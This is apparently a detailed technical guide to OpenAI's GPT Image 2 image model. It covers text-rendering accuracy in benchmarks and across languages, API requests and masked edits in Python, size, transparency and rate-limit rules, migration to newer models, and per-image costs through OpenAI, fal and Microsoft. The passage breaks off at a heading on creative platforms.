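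A stricter kind of test gave GPT Image 2 much lower marks. Hong and Zhou (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation*, asked models to copy passages from Wikipedia onto a plain white page. They used 500 passages and cut them to 64, 128, 256 or 512 words. Software for optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text back into text, then read the pages, and they compared the result with the original. The error rate is

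(S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of wrong items, D the number missing, I the number added and N the number in the original. The items can be characters or words. GPT Image 2 had a character error rate of 4.9% and a word error rate of 28.3%. GPT Image 1.5, at medium quality, had rates of 9.1% and 34.7%.

A character error rate of 4.9% is consistent with more than one word in four being wrong. If errors fall at random, a six-letter word has a chance of 1 − 0.951⁶, or about 26%, of containing at least one. A missing space also counts as one character error but makes two words wrong. Some of the errors may come from the OCR software. Hong and Zhou tried a second program on other models' pictures and got similar rates, so the choice of program probably matters little, but both programs could misread the same cramped letters.

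The contrast with UltraText Bench probably comes more from how the tests read the pictures than from text length, since both tests include texts of thousands of characters. OCR software can misread a correct letter, while a judge model that already has the right wording can overlook a wrong one. The image model's true accuracy on long texts may well lie between the two results. Anyone who needs an error rate for their own menus or slides will have to measure it on those.

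### Japanese, Korean, Hindi, Bengali and Arabic

At launch OpenAI claimed "significant gains" in five languages written in non-Latin scripts, which PetaPixel and Engadget listed as Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali. OpenAI's samples included a Korean advertisement for a guesthouse and a shelf of nine art books in Indian and other languages. These samples show that the model can produce such pictures, but OpenAI chose them, and Engadget's three trials did not test text in any of the five languages.

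Independent evidence on GPT Image 2 is strong only for Chinese. For other languages, the closest substitute is *MULTITEXTEDIT* (2026), which tested 12 earlier systems, including GPT Image 1.5. The study translated the text on 300 poster templates into 12 languages and requested the same change in every version. A judge model scored the results from 0 to 5. Its scores matched those of native speakers fairly well, with an agreement of 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

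| Language | Named by OpenAI at launch | Independent score for GPT Image 2 | Average drop from English in 12 earlier systems (points out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Yes | 98.61 to 99.48 out of 100 in UltraText Bench | 0.30 |
| Japanese | Yes | None found | 0.43 |
| Korean | Yes | None found | 0.54 |
| Bengali | Yes | None found | 0.70 |
| Hindi | Yes | None found | Not tested |
| Arabic | No | None found | 0.78 |

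GPT Image 1.5 scored 4.05 in English and an average of 3.53 in the other eleven languages. Nano Banana 2, which was released before GPT Image 2, scored 4.10 in English and 4.00 in the others, so it had already closed most of the gap between them. GPT Image 2 may well have done the same, given its progress in Chinese, but that progress doesn't show how well it handles Bengali or Arabic.

Mistakes differ from script to script. In Arabic, which is written from right to left with joined letters, the systems put characters in the wrong order or distorted their shapes while keeping the poster's design intact. Bengali combines consonants into compound signs and attaches vowel marks to them, and a small flaw in a mark can change the text. Hindi's script works in a similar way, so it may have the same problems, but the Bengali results don't prove that it does. In Chinese, Japanese and Korean, the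 systems sometimes produced plausible-looking but incorrect characters.

Latin letters can cause the same trouble when a language relies on accents. The Vietnamese word "mẹ" means mother, but "me", without the dot, means tamarind. Someone who doesn't know Vietnamese would hardly notice the missing dot.

Small text can fail even in Chinese. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) shows a street scene in which GPT Image 2 got the main headers right but filled the vertical posters and small details with largely illegible characters. The report comes from the developers of a competing model, who had reason to choose an example that favored their own, so the example doesn't show how often this happens. But *WeGenBench* (2026), which has 1,000 text prompts in each of two languages, also describes non-English characters and many separate pieces of text as a significant challenge for image models.

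For any of these languages, pasting an approved translation into the prompt is safer than asking the model to translate, because the model could then get either the translation or the drawing wrong. A native reader should check the finished picture at full size. For Arabic and Hindi, where there is the least evidence, a designer may save time by generating the picture without words and adding the text in layout software.

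### Why precise layouts can still fail

OpenAI wrote at launch that the new model could render small text and dense compositions. But its developer guide warns that GPT Image models in general "can still struggle with precise text placement and clarity" and may have difficulty with structured or layout-sensitive compositions. The guide gives no failure rates.

GPT Image 2's average of 99.41 for position and layout in UltraText Bench is only weak evidence against this, because the benchmark checks position roughly. It divides each picture into a three-by-three grid and records which cell each text belongs in. In a picture 1,024 pixels wide, a label could move 300 pixels sideways and stay in the correct cell. On a menu, that could be enough to put a price beside the wrong dish. The layout score should catch some of these errors, but the judge has no exact coordinates to compare with.

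Errors of position also have little effect on the overall score, even when the judge detects them. A picture that got zero for position and 100 for everything else would still total 97.5. In one of GPT Image 2's pictures, a plate with a shop's opening hours was at the bottom left when the prompt called for the bottom right, and the judge gave it 10 for position.

The detail in the prompts probably helps too. The bakery prompt describes a wooden sign about 120 centimetres wide and 40 high, with letters roughly 6 centimetres tall, and also specifies the chalkboard, the brass plate and the light. A prompt like "a bakery with its name and opening hours" leaves most of those details open and may produce a less orderly result.

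A model with high average accuracy can also fail often on long documents. Suppose it gets each line of text right 99% of the time and that errors are independent. A six-line poster will then be entirely correct about 94% of the time (0.99⁶), but a 40-line menu only about 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰). A restaurant that needs every line to be right would have to reject about one menu in three.

Very dense pages also leave few pixels for each character. The code picture with the deformed letters measured 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Even if the text had filled the whole picture, each of its 5,230 characters would have had only about 200 pixels, or a square of 14 by 14. A larger picture would give each letter more room, but Hong and Zhou found no additional benefit from higher resolutions in their tests. Cutting the text or spreading it over several pictures is a better first step.

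For wording that must be exact, such as medicine doses, contract terms or a long price list, the safest method is to have GPT Image 2 draw the background with an empty space, then add the text in layout software. The software prints exactly what someone types, and prices can be changed later without generating a new picture. The model's own lettering is more useful when it is part of the scene, such as chalk on a board or paint on a shop window, and short enough to proofread in a minute.

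## Generating and editing images through the API

Developers who call gpt-image-2 through the API can set things that ChatGPT users can only ask for, such as the exact size in pixels, the file format and the part of a picture to edit. They also have to handle timeouts, rate limits and blocked requests themselves. The model closes to API requests on 10 February 2027, so new code should keep the model name and settings in one place, where they are easy to change.

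### Choosing between the Image API and the Responses API

The Image API takes a single request and returns a finished image. It has two endpoints (addresses that receive requests), one for generating images from text and one for editing images that a program uploads. With the Responses API, the program sends a message to a language model, which can call an image model as a tool. OpenAI recommends the Image API for making a single image from one prompt, and the Responses API for products in which people refine an image through conversation.

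A shop that needs 500 product pictures from fixed prompts is better off with the Image API. The language model in the Responses API would rewrite the prompts, and its tokens would add to the bill. The Responses API suits an app for designing birthday cards, because a customer can look at a card and type "now make it look realistic". The program sends that message with the ID of the previous response, so the edit applies to the right picture.

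By default, the language model decides whether a message calls for a new picture or an edit. Developers can force either one by setting the `action` field to "generate" or "edit". Forcing an edit when the conversation contains no picture causes an error, so the default is safer unless the app has separate buttons for generating and editing.

According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide from September 2026, some organisations may have to complete a verification process in their account settings before they can use the model.

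### A minimal request

This Python program asks gpt-image-2 for one picture and saves it:

```python
import base64
from openai import OpenAI

client = OpenAI()  # reads the API key from the environment

result = client.images.generate(
    model="gpt-image-2",
    prompt="A watercolour of a fox asleep in a snowy garden",
    size="1536x1024",
    quality="low",
    output_format="jpeg",
)

image = base64.b64decode(result.data[0].b64_json)
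with open("fox.jpg", "wb") as f:
    f.write(image)
```

The API returns the picture as base64, which writes a file's bytes as letters, digits and a few symbols so that they can be sent in a text response. Every three bytes become four characters, so a 3 MB picture arrives as about 4 MB of text. The second-to-last step in the program turns that text back into image data. DALL·E could return a web link that worked for an hour, but GPT Image models always return base64, so the program has to store the picture itself.

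Only the prompt and the model name matter much here, and the model name is easy to forget. In May 2026, OpenAI's API reference, *Images*, listed DALL·E 2 as the usual default for generating images and GPT Image 1.5 as the default for editing them, but OpenAI has since shut down both models. The same reference listed a limit of 32,000 characters per prompt and a range of one to ten images per request.

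### Which sizes work

A custom size for gpt-image-2 has to meet four conditions:

- Both edges are multiples of 16 pixels.
- Neither edge is longer than 3,840 pixels.
- The longer edge is at most three times the shorter one.
- The picture has between 655,360 and 8,294,400 pixels in total.

The first condition rules out one of the most common screen sizes, 1920x1080.

| Size | Total pixels | Result |
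|---|---|---|
| 1920x1080 | 2,073,600 | Fails, because 1080 ÷ 16 = 67.5 |
| 1920x1088 | 2,088,960 | Passes, because 1088 ÷ 16 = 68 |
| 800x800 | 640,000 | Fails, with too few pixels |
| 3840x1088 | 4,177,920 | Fails, with a ratio of about 3.5:1 |
| 2880x2880 | 8,294,400 | Passes, as the largest possible square |
| 3840x2160 | 8,294,400 | Passes, exactly at the limits for edge length and total pixels |

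For a full-HD screen, a program can request 1920x1088 and trim four rows of pixels from the top and four from the bottom. The prompt should then specify that text stay away from those edges.

Print sizes are harder to request. An A4 page at 300 pixels per inch measures 2480 by 3508 pixels, which breaks two of the rules because 3508 is not a multiple of 16 and the total, about 8.7 million pixels, is over the limit. The developer could request 2416x3424, which has nearly the same shape and prints at about 292 pixels per inch, a difference few readers would notice.

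In its launch post, OpenAI promised developers "resolutions up to 2K", which is below these limits, probably because it was advertising only the sizes it was reasonably confident about. The May reference listed 3840x2160 as the maximum for gpt-image-2 but labeled anything above 2560x1440 experimental. OpenAI's guide uses "2K" for 2048x2048 and 2048x1152, and "4K" for 3840x2160 and its portrait version.

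The current guide lists both 4K sizes among the popular ones for gpt-image-2 and uses the word "experimental" only for the 2.5 models. OpenAI has not announced that gpt-image-2 has become more reliable at large sizes, so it makes sense to keep treating them as experimental. The 2K square may also be experimental, since 2048x2048 has 4,194,304 pixels and OpenAI's threshold for the 2.5 models is 3,686,400, the total in a 2560x1440 picture.

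### Quality, file format and previews

The quality field accepts low, medium, high or auto. Quality and size both default to auto, which makes the time and cost of each picture harder to predict, so a program that makes many pictures should set both explicitly.

The API returns images as PNG files unless the program requests JPEG or WebP. OpenAI says JPEG is faster than PNG, so it suits previews and photographs. PNG keeps every pixel exactly, so it is better for images that the program will edit again.

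JPEG and WebP also have a compression field that runs from 0 to 100, and OpenAI's documentation is unclear about whether higher values make files smaller or larger. According to the guide, a value of 50 compresses the image by 50%, which suggests that higher values make files smaller. But the May reference gives 100 as the default, and maximum compression would be an odd default. The field may instead work like the quality slider in photo software, where 100 keeps the most detail. Saving one picture at 50 and at 100 and comparing the file sizes will show which is correct.

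A program can stream up to three partial images to show users while they wait for the final one. It may receive fewer if the final image is finished early, and each partial image adds 100 image output tokens to the bill. OpenAI's model page for gpt-image-2 lists streaming as "not supported", but the May reference described partial images for GPT Image models without excluding gpt-image-2. Perhaps the model page refers to streaming text. An app that depends on previews needs testing with gpt-image-2.

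OpenAI lists only one dated snapshot of the model, gpt-image-2-2026-04-21, so that name and gpt-image-2 should currently select the same version. Requesting the dated name still records exactly which version made an image.

### Transparent backgrounds

A transparent background lets a designer put a logo or product on any page. In May, a request to GPT Image 2 for transparency still returned an error, but on 20 August OpenAI added a preview of the feature to both gpt-image-2 and its snapshot. Developers have to set the background field to "transparent" and choose PNG or WebP, because JPEG has no alpha channel, the part of the file that stores how opaque each pixel is, from 0 (invisible) to 255 (solid).

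OpenAI has since rewritten its tutorial on transparent images for the 2.5 models but kept the sample pictures from GPT Image 2. The 2.5 and 2.6 models are safer for new work that needs transparency, because OpenAI introduced the feature in gpt-image-2 only as a preview.

Transparent files from the preview are worth inspecting. In the OpenAI forum thread *Transparent backgrounds are now available in preview for GPT-Image-2 in the API*, one developer found that the solid parts of a car had alpha values of 252 to 254, mostly 253. At 253, about 0.8% of the background shows through, which is hard to see, but software that looks for fully solid pixels would find none there. Setting every alpha value above 250 to 255 fixes this. The same developer found thin halos around objects, and a see-through die became opaque when they asked for a different colour. Another user was happy with product shots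 and said the edges were cleaner than expected. Both tests were informal, but they suggest that the preview handles simple products more reliably than see-through materials such as glass.

Asking for transparency in the prompt alone is not enough. APIYI, a company that resells access to the model, warns that the model may paint an opaque copy of the grey and white checkerboard that image editors use to represent transparency. The background field produces a real alpha channel, but it cannot override a prompt that describes a whole scene around the object.

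### Making an edit

Suppose a furniture shop has a photograph of a waiting room and wants to replace one white chair with an oak chair from its catalogue. The program uploads both pictures to the edit endpoint:

```python
result = client.images.edit(
    model="gpt-image-2",
    image=[open("room.png", "rb"), open("oak_chair.png", "rb")],
    mask=open("mask.png", "rb"),
    prompt=(
        "Image 1 is a photo of a waiting room. Image 2 shows an oak chair. "
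        "Change only the white chair by the window in image 1: replace it "
        "with the chair from image 2. Keep the camera angle, lighting, "
        "colours, wall sign and all other furniture unchanged. "
        "Add no text or logos."
    ),
    size="1536x1024",
    quality="medium",
)
```

When a request includes several images, the prompt first gives each one a role. The model accepts up to 16 input images, and OpenAI recommends numbering them and stating what each one supplies, such as the subject, clothing, style or background. Without roles, a model asked to put a chair from a catalogue photo into a photo of a waiting room might copy the catalogue photo's style or put the waiting room's chair into the catalogue photo instead.

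The prompt then states the change, using the word "only", and lists what has to stay the same. In OpenAI's furniture example, that list includes the camera angle, room lighting, floor shadows and surrounding objects. For small edits, OpenAI also suggests mentioning saturation and contrast, which can shift across the whole picture and go unnoticed until someone compares it with the original.

An optional mask marks the area to edit. It is a second image, the same size as the first input image, with an alpha channel whose fully transparent parts show where the model should make the change. A plain black-and-white drawing won't work because it has no alpha channel, but OpenAI provides a short script that adds one by using each pixel's brightness as its opacity. Black becomes transparent and editable, while white becomes opaque. Designers who usually paint the editable area white will need to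 invert their mask first, or it will mark everything except the area they want to change.

OpenAI has published two size limits for masks, 4 MB in the May reference and 50 MB in the current guide. A PNG under 4 MB satisfies both.

Even a perfect mask guides an edit without strictly limiting it. OpenAI describes masking with GPT Image as "entirely prompt-based" and warns that the model may not follow the mask's exact shape. If you replace a chair, for example, the new one may be wider than the masked area, and details outside that area can change as well. The 2.5 and 2.6 models also accept markup, such as a red circle drawn on a separate layer, but gpt-image-2 does not.

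If the rest of the photograph must stay identical, OpenAI's advice is to composite the edit into the original. This means taking the new chair from the edited picture and everything else from the old one. For each pixel, the software calculates

result = m × edited + (1 − m) × original

where m is 1 inside the area of the chair and 0 outside it. Outside the area, the result is exactly the original pixel. Values between 0 and 1 along the border soften the join. The area has to include the chair's shadow, or the old shadow will remain on the floor.

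Compositing works only if the two pictures line up. gpt-image-2 can't return a 12-megapixel photograph at full size, so the program could cut out a 1536x1024 section around the chair, edit it and paste it back. Saving the final picture as a PNG avoids the slight changes that JPEG compression would make to pixels everywhere.

### Input fidelity and drift

Code written for older models may contain the input_fidelity field, which controlled how closely the model preserved details from uploaded pictures. Developers need to delete it when they switch to gpt-image-2, because the model processes every input at high fidelity and the API does not allow any other setting. As a result, edits with reference images can use more input tokens. The 2.6 models don't need the field either.

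OpenAI warns that even at high fidelity, repeated edits can change details the user wanted to keep. It doesn't explain why, but judging by the loose masks, the model probably regenerates the whole picture each time, including the parts nobody asked it to change. If the first edit slightly alters a face, the second edit then uses the altered face as its reference. Luma offers the model in its own product, and its guide, *GPT Image 2*, also lists loss of quality over a series of edits as a weakness. The guide recommends upscaling the picture between edits, which may restore sharpness but can't bring back the original face.

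OpenAI suggests using each result as the input for the next edit, making one change at a time and repeating the list of details to preserve. This is a good way to find out which instruction works. For the final version, it may be better to make each edit from the original photograph. If a furniture shop replaces a chair, a lamp and a rug in sequence, the model redraws a sign on the wall three times. The shop can keep the sign unchanged by editing the original separately for each object and compositing the three new objects into it. That only works when the objects don't overlap or cast shadows on one another. Otherwise, a single prompt with all three changes is worth trying.

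### Waiting times and rate limits

OpenAI says complex prompts can take up to two minutes, and Luma reports three minutes or more for high-quality images at 4K. Many web servers and apps time out long before that. A program should therefore allow a long timeout and preferably run the job in the background, so the user can close the page and come back.

OpenAI limits how many images an organisation can make per minute. The limit rises automatically as the organisation buys more credit.

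| Usage tier | Images per minute | Tokens per minute | Time for 1,000 images at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Not available | Not available | Not available |
| Build | 20 | 250,000 | 50 minutes |
| Launch | 150 | 3,000,000 | Just under 7 minutes |
| Grow | 250 | 8,000,000 | 4 minutes |

These limits apply to organisations and projects, so all users of an app share them. On the Build tier, a class of 30 students who request images at the same time will exceed the limit. One developer complained in the forum thread on the launch that even the top tier's limit was far below the 5,000 requests a minute they had with Google's Nano Banana 2.

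Short bursts of requests can cause errors even when the total for the minute is low. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* gives the example of a limit of 60 requests a minute that OpenAI may also enforce second by second. A program on the Build tier should therefore send about one image request every three seconds instead of 20 at once. The Batch API, which supports gpt-image-2, accepts large collections of requests without using up the normal limits and suits work that isn't urgent, such as a catalogue due the next day.

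### Which errors to retry

Some errors go away after a pause, but others recur until someone changes the request or pays a bill. To tell them apart, the program has to check the error code as well as the HTTP status, because OpenAI uses 429 both for sending requests too quickly and for running out of credit.

| Error | Cause | Retry? |
|---|---|---|
| 429, rate limit reached | Too many requests, images or tokens | Yes, after a delay |
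| 429, slow_down | Traffic rose too quickly | Yes, at a lower rate |
| 500 | A fault on OpenAI's servers | Yes, after a short wait |
| 503, server_is_overloaded | Too little capacity for the model | Yes, after a delay |
| 429, credit_balance_exhausted | No prepaid credit left | No, add credit |
| 429, spend or usage limit exceeded | A monthly limit | No, raise the limit or wait for the reset |
| 401 | A wrong or revoked API key, among other causes | No, correct the credentials |
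| image_generation_user_error | A problem with the prompt or input image | No, change the request |

Until OpenAI changed its errors on 2 September, some endpoints returned a 503 with the code `slow_down` for both rapid traffic and overload, so programs written before then may misclassify some of these errors.

When the response has a Retry-After header, the program should wait at least that many seconds. Without one, OpenAI recommends exponential backoff, which means waiting longer after each failure, for example 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds. Adding a small random delay keeps many copies of a program from retrying at the same moment. Failed requests also count towards the limit, so retrying without waiting makes the problem worse.

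OpenAI's software libraries automatically retry requests after some errors. If the library makes up to three attempts per call and the developer's code runs that call up to three times, one failed image can lead to nine requests. Developers should turn off one set of retries or count both toward a single limit.

Retrying for a few seconds won't get an app through a longer outage. OpenAI's *Increased error rate with image generation in the API* (2026) records an incident on 7 May 2026 in which recovery came about an hour and three quarters after the first notice. An app that queues unfinished jobs can complete them later without asking users to start again.

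A blocked request returns an error with the code moderation_blocked. The error may also include the stage of the block and one or more broad categories, such as harassment, self-harm, sexual or violence. The stage is "input" if the prompt or an uploaded picture caused the block, "output" if the generated picture or a later check did, and in rare cases "unknown".

OpenAI advises against automatically retrying an output block without changing the prompt or input. A retry would produce a different picture, but it may well be blocked too, since four of the five blocked pictures in the UltraText Bench tests came from the same prompt. A person should reword the request. OpenAI suggests showing users a general message and keeping the stage and category mainly for the developer's logs, along with the request ID that OpenAI's support team would need. A hint can still help users. For example, an app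 could tell someone whose poster mocks a colleague to remove the insults and describe the picture neutrally.

### Testing a move to Images 2.6

The first step in OpenAI's procedure is to save typical prompts, reference images and results from gpt-image-2, including difficult edits, exact text, product shapes and transparent pictures. Developers should do this by 10 February, while the model still works, because afterwards they can compare a new model only with the results they kept. A program can look up the shutdown date in the API's list of models, where it is an optional field.

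If gpt-image-2's pictures are good enough, OpenAI recommends trying Flare from the 2.6 release as the replacement first and checking whether it is faster at acceptable quality. If gpt-image-2 falls short on a complex task, Sunburst is the first model to try. If Sunburst passes, Flare is worth testing on the same prompts.

In the first comparison, testers change only the model and keep the same prompt, reference images, size, quality and file format. OpenAI also advises leaving complexity at its default. The size rules are the same for both models, so existing sizes should carry over. But "medium" quality may not look the same on both, as OpenAI warned when it released the 2.5 models. The testers then check text, layout, faces and the details that an edit should have preserved. For a series of edits, they also need to check every intermediate picture, or they won't know which edit changed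 a logo.

They should adjust quality or complexity only after that, one at a time, and repeat each request to see how often the result is acceptable. If gpt-image-2 produces 18 acceptable pictures out of 20 in a small test and Flare produces 16, the difference could easily be chance. The same rates in a larger test, 180 and 160 out of 200, would be much harder to attribute to chance.

The last step is to send a small share of real traffic to the new model and watch response times, failures, retries and the cost per accepted image. That cost is the price of one attempt divided by the share of attempts that people accept. If attempts cost 4 cents and half are accepted, each accepted image costs 8 cents, compared with about 6.7 cents if attempts cost 6 cents and 90% are accepted. OpenAI recommends moving one workflow at a time, so the furniture shop could switch its simple product pictures first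 and keep the difficult room edits on gpt-image-2 a little longer. The shop should finish well before February, because after the shutdown it can't switch back if something goes wrong.

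## Working out the cost and choosing a supplier

Most GPT Image 2 images cost between half a cent and 40 cents, and the quality setting affects the price far more than anything else. Developers who need only this model have little reason to buy it anywhere but OpenAI, because the larger intermediaries charge about the same. fal makes more sense for teams that use many companies' models, Microsoft for companies already using its cloud, and a subscription platform such as Artlist for designers who don't write code.

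### What OpenAI charges for

OpenAI bills for three kinds of tokens: the text of the prompt, any pictures the user uploads, and the picture the model generates. In June 2026 OpenAI's *API Pricing* listed GPT Image 2 at $5 per million text input tokens, $8 per million image input tokens and $30 per million image output tokens. The price of a request in dollars is therefore

(5 × text tokens + 8 × image input tokens + 30 × image output tokens) / 1,000,000

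OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* confirms that the 2.5 models have the same rates, and output from the 2.6 models also costs $30 per million tokens. The bill can still differ, because a newer model can use more or fewer tokens at the same quality setting.

The Batch API halves input and output prices for buyers who can wait up to 24 hours for results. In September, OpenAI's price list showed gpt-image-2 at exactly half its June rates. Those are probably the Batch prices, so they are too low to use when budgeting for immediate requests.

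OpenAI also offers a 75% discount on cached inputs, which are inputs it has recently processed and can reuse. For GPT Image 2, the discount applies only in the Responses API, so a shop that repeatedly sends the same reference photo to the edit endpoint pays full price every time. The Responses API doesn't include cached image tokens in the usage figures it returns, so developers can see the discount only on their bills.

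### The price of one picture

OpenAI publishes GPT Image 2's output prices for three common sizes. For other sizes it provides an online calculator but no formula. A developer worked one out and posted it on OpenAI's forum in *Gpt-image-2 output pricing calculator*:

output tokens = q × s × (2,000,000 + width × height) / 4,000,000, rounded up

Here q is 16 for low quality, 48 for medium and 96 for high, and s is q times the shorter edge divided by the longer edge, rounded to the nearest whole number. For a 1536x1024 picture at medium quality, q is 48 and s is 32, so the formula gives 1,372 tokens, which cost 4.1 cents.

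The formula reproduces all nine prices in OpenAI's table. It also gives 13,342 tokens for a 3840x2160 picture at high quality, the same number OpenAI charged Simon Willison for one in *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?* (2026). OpenAI could change its method, so a program should record the token counts returned with each picture.

The first two rows of this table are OpenAI's prices, and the rest come from the formula.

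| Size | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1024x1024 | $0.006 | $0.053 | $0.211 |
| 1536x1024 or 1024x1536 | $0.005 | $0.041 | $0.165 |
| 2048x2048 | $0.012 | $0.107 | $0.428 |
| 3840x2160 | $0.011 | $0.100 | $0.400 |
| 2880x2880 | $0.020 | $0.178 | $0.712 |

A square picture can cost more than a wider one with more pixels. A 1536x1024 picture has 50% more pixels than a 1024x1024 one but costs 22% less at medium quality, and a 4K landscape costs less than a 2K square, which has half as many pixels. A longer, narrower shape lowers s in the formula, which can outweigh the extra pixels. Someone who needs a 1024-pixel square can save money by generating a 1536x1024 picture and cropping the sides, as long as the prompt keeps the subject in the middle.

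### A draft, a catalogue and an edit

The watercolour fox from the API example, at 1536x1024 and low quality, uses 158 output tokens, which cost $0.0047. The short prompt adds about a hundredth of a cent. If the app also shows the user three partial images at 100 tokens each, they add $0.009, almost twice the cost of the final image. At high quality, the same previews would add only about 5% to the cost.

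Now suppose a shop wants 1,000 square product pictures at 1024x1024, each with a prompt of 200 tokens.

| Quality | Immediate requests | Batch API |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $6.88 | $3.44 |
| Medium | $53.68 | $26.84 |
| High | $211.72 | $105.86 |

These totals are for pictures made from text alone. A shop selling real products would normally upload a photograph of each one, and so pay for image input too. In June, OpenAI's *Images and vision* explained how to count input tokens for GPT Image 1 but not for GPT Image 2. A forum post titled *OpenAI must document the input image pricing of gpt-image-2 (so I did)* reports measurements for GPT Image 2 from about 100 edits.

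According to those measurements, a 1024x1024 photograph uses 1,024 tokens, and no picture uses more than 1,536, however large it is. One such photograph per product would add $8.19 to the catalogue's cost at normal rates, more than all the output would cost at low quality. Shrinking the photographs to 512x512 would save nothing, because each would still be billed as 1,024 tokens.

Reference images matter most in complicated edits. For example, a furniture shop might upload a 1536x1024 photograph of a room and three 1024x1024 catalogue photographs, and request a new 1536x1024 picture at medium quality.

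| Part of the request | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 150 | $0.0008 |
| Room photograph | 1,536 | $0.0123 |
| Three catalogue photographs | 3,072 | $0.0246 |
| Finished picture | 1,372 | $0.0412 |
| Total | 6,130 | $0.0788 |

The uploaded images account for nearly half the bill. Choosing low quality would cut the total only to about 4.2 cents, because input costs the same at every quality setting. Leaving out a catalogue photograph the edit doesn't need saves 0.8 cents each time.

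With the Responses API, you also pay for the language model that handles the conversation. If that model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 300, then at OpenAI's September rates GPT-6 Astra would add 3.5 cents, GPT-6 Sol 0.7 cents and GPT-6 Luna less than 0.05 cents. Astra's charge would nearly double the price of a medium picture and is about seven times the price of a low-quality draft. A smaller model may be good enough to pass on an instruction such as "make the sky darker", provided its documentation confirms that it can call the image tool.

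Longer conversations cost more because the language model may have to read earlier messages and pictures again. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, one 1024x1024 picture uses 1,229 tokens, so the 2,000 tokens above cover only one such picture and a few hundred words.

### When a dearer setting saves money

The cost per accepted image also helps with choosing a quality setting. It is *p* / *a*, where *p* is the price of one attempt and *a* is the share of attempts that people accept. If the shop accepts 80% of its medium-quality product pictures, it needs about 1,250 attempts to get 1,000 usable ones, and the bill rises from $53.68 to $67.10. The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, so it doesn't help with a prompt the model can't follow.

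Counting only OpenAI's charges, high quality rarely makes a usable picture cheaper. Each attempt costs four times as much as at medium, so high saves money only if its acceptance rate is more than four times as high. That can happen with a difficult picture. If people accept 15% of medium attempts and 75% of high ones, a usable 1536x1024 picture costs 27 cents at medium and 22 cents at high.

But somebody has to look at every attempt, and their time often costs more than the picture. If checking one attempt costs *r*, the formula becomes

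(p + r) / a

The next table is based on a reviewer who earns $24 an hour and accepts 50% of low-quality pictures, 80% of medium and 90% of high. These percentages are invented for the example.

| Quality | No checking cost | 30 seconds per check | 5 minutes per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.01 | $0.41 | $4.01 |
| Medium | $0.05 | $0.30 | $2.55 |
| High | $0.18 | $0.41 | $2.41 |

The low quality setting is cheapest when checking an image is free, medium when checking takes half a minute, and high when it takes five minutes, as it might for a bilingual poster. If a team spends five minutes checking each image, rejected attempts are a bigger concern than token prices.

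Real acceptance rates depend on the job. In UltraText Bench, GPT Image 2 did very well at long texts on the low setting, so paying for high quality to get correct words may be a waste. Joe (2026), in *GPT Image 2 low vs medium vs high*, found that medium gave the best balance of quality and speed and that high was much slower. Willison got a better result when he spent more. He asked for a crowded scene with a hidden raccoon holding a ham radio and couldn't find the raccoon in the picture made with default settings. The raccoon was there in a picture made at 3840x2160 and high quality, which cost about 40 cents. He described only one picture for each combination of settings, so the missing raccoon may have been bad luck. He also changed the size and quality together, so their effects can't be separated.

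A common way to save money is to generate several drafts at low quality, then rerun the best prompt at high quality. But the rerun produces a new image, which may not keep the draft's composition. Uploading the chosen draft and asking for a more detailed version should preserve more of the composition, and costs about 1.2 cents extra for the input.

### Buying through fal

fal sells access to more than 1,000 image, video, audio and 3D models through one API. It has offered GPT Image 2 since 21 April 2026, the day OpenAI released it. fal charges OpenAI's token rates and rounds each total up to the next hundredth of a cent. Its price for a 1024x1024 picture at medium quality is $0.053, the same as OpenAI's.

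The easiest way to overspend on fal is to leave out the quality field, because fal then defaults to high quality. At fal's default size of 1024x768, a high-quality image costs 14.5 cents, while a low-quality one costs half a cent.

fal's documentation on sizes is unreliable. It lists a price for 1920x1080, although it also requires both edges to be multiples of 16, and three of its presets have fewer pixels than its stated minimum. fal may adjust these sizes automatically, so it is worth checking the dimensions of the first file before ordering a thousand.

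In exchange, fal offers a queue that can notify the buyer's server when a picture is ready, and it returns the picture as a web link, which is easier to handle than OpenAI's base64 text. fal also permits commercial use of the pictures. Setting the field `sync_mode` to true keeps a picture out of fal's request history. fal doesn't say whether this also applies to the prompt, so a buyer with confidential prompts should ask how long fal keeps them.

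fal's *What Is GPT Image 2?* (2026) promotes making a small picture at low quality and enlarging it with fal's upscaler, and calls this a cost trick that OpenAI's API can't offer directly. Buyers can do the same by sending a picture from OpenAI to any upscaling service. The saving is large compared with 40 cents for a high-quality 4K picture, but fal's own price for a low-quality 4K picture is only 1.2 cents. An upscaler also can't be relied on to correct a misspelled label.

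fal also promises higher speed and says it is not simply a reseller, but it gives no timings for comparison. Customers can supply their own OpenAI key and have fal send requests through their own OpenAI account, which suggests that at least those pictures come from OpenAI's servers. Anyone who does this should create a separate key with a spending limit, since whoever holds the key can run up charges.

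### Buying through Microsoft

Microsoft sells GPT Image 2 in Foundry, the part of its Azure cloud where companies choose and run AI models. *Introducing OpenAI's GPT-image-2 in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) announced it on 21 April at OpenAI's token rates. Microsoft and fal also list a rate of $10 per million text output tokens that isn't on OpenAI's June price list. GPT Image 2 returns only pictures, so this charge may never apply, but the first bill will show whether it does.

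For a company that already uses Azure, the main attraction of buying through Microsoft is simpler administration. Microsoft promises one licence and one bill across its model catalogue, and customers can reserve capacity instead of paying per request. Getting a new supplier through a large company's legal and security checks can take months, so simpler administration matters more than a small difference in price.

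Microsoft adds its own content filters to OpenAI's. It blocks uploaded photorealistic pictures of minors, which could make Foundry unsuitable for a school photographer or a children's clothing shop. It also monitors use for abuse. The catalogue doesn't state how long prompts and pictures are kept, so a buyer would have to check the contract.

Foundry automatically shrinks a picture that exceeds the pixel limit. This avoids an error, but a print shop could receive a smaller file than it ordered. Moneypenny also says the model can search the web and produce sets of several images. OpenAI describes those as features of Thinking mode in ChatGPT, so Foundry may not include them.

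Moneypenny called the model "generally available", but Microsoft's documentation has listed it as a public preview. A company that needs guaranteed uptime should ask Microsoft which is correct for its region. It should also ask for the retirement date, because OpenAI's shutdown date of 10 February 2027 applies to OpenAI's API, and Microsoft may retire the model on a different date.

### Buying through a creative platform

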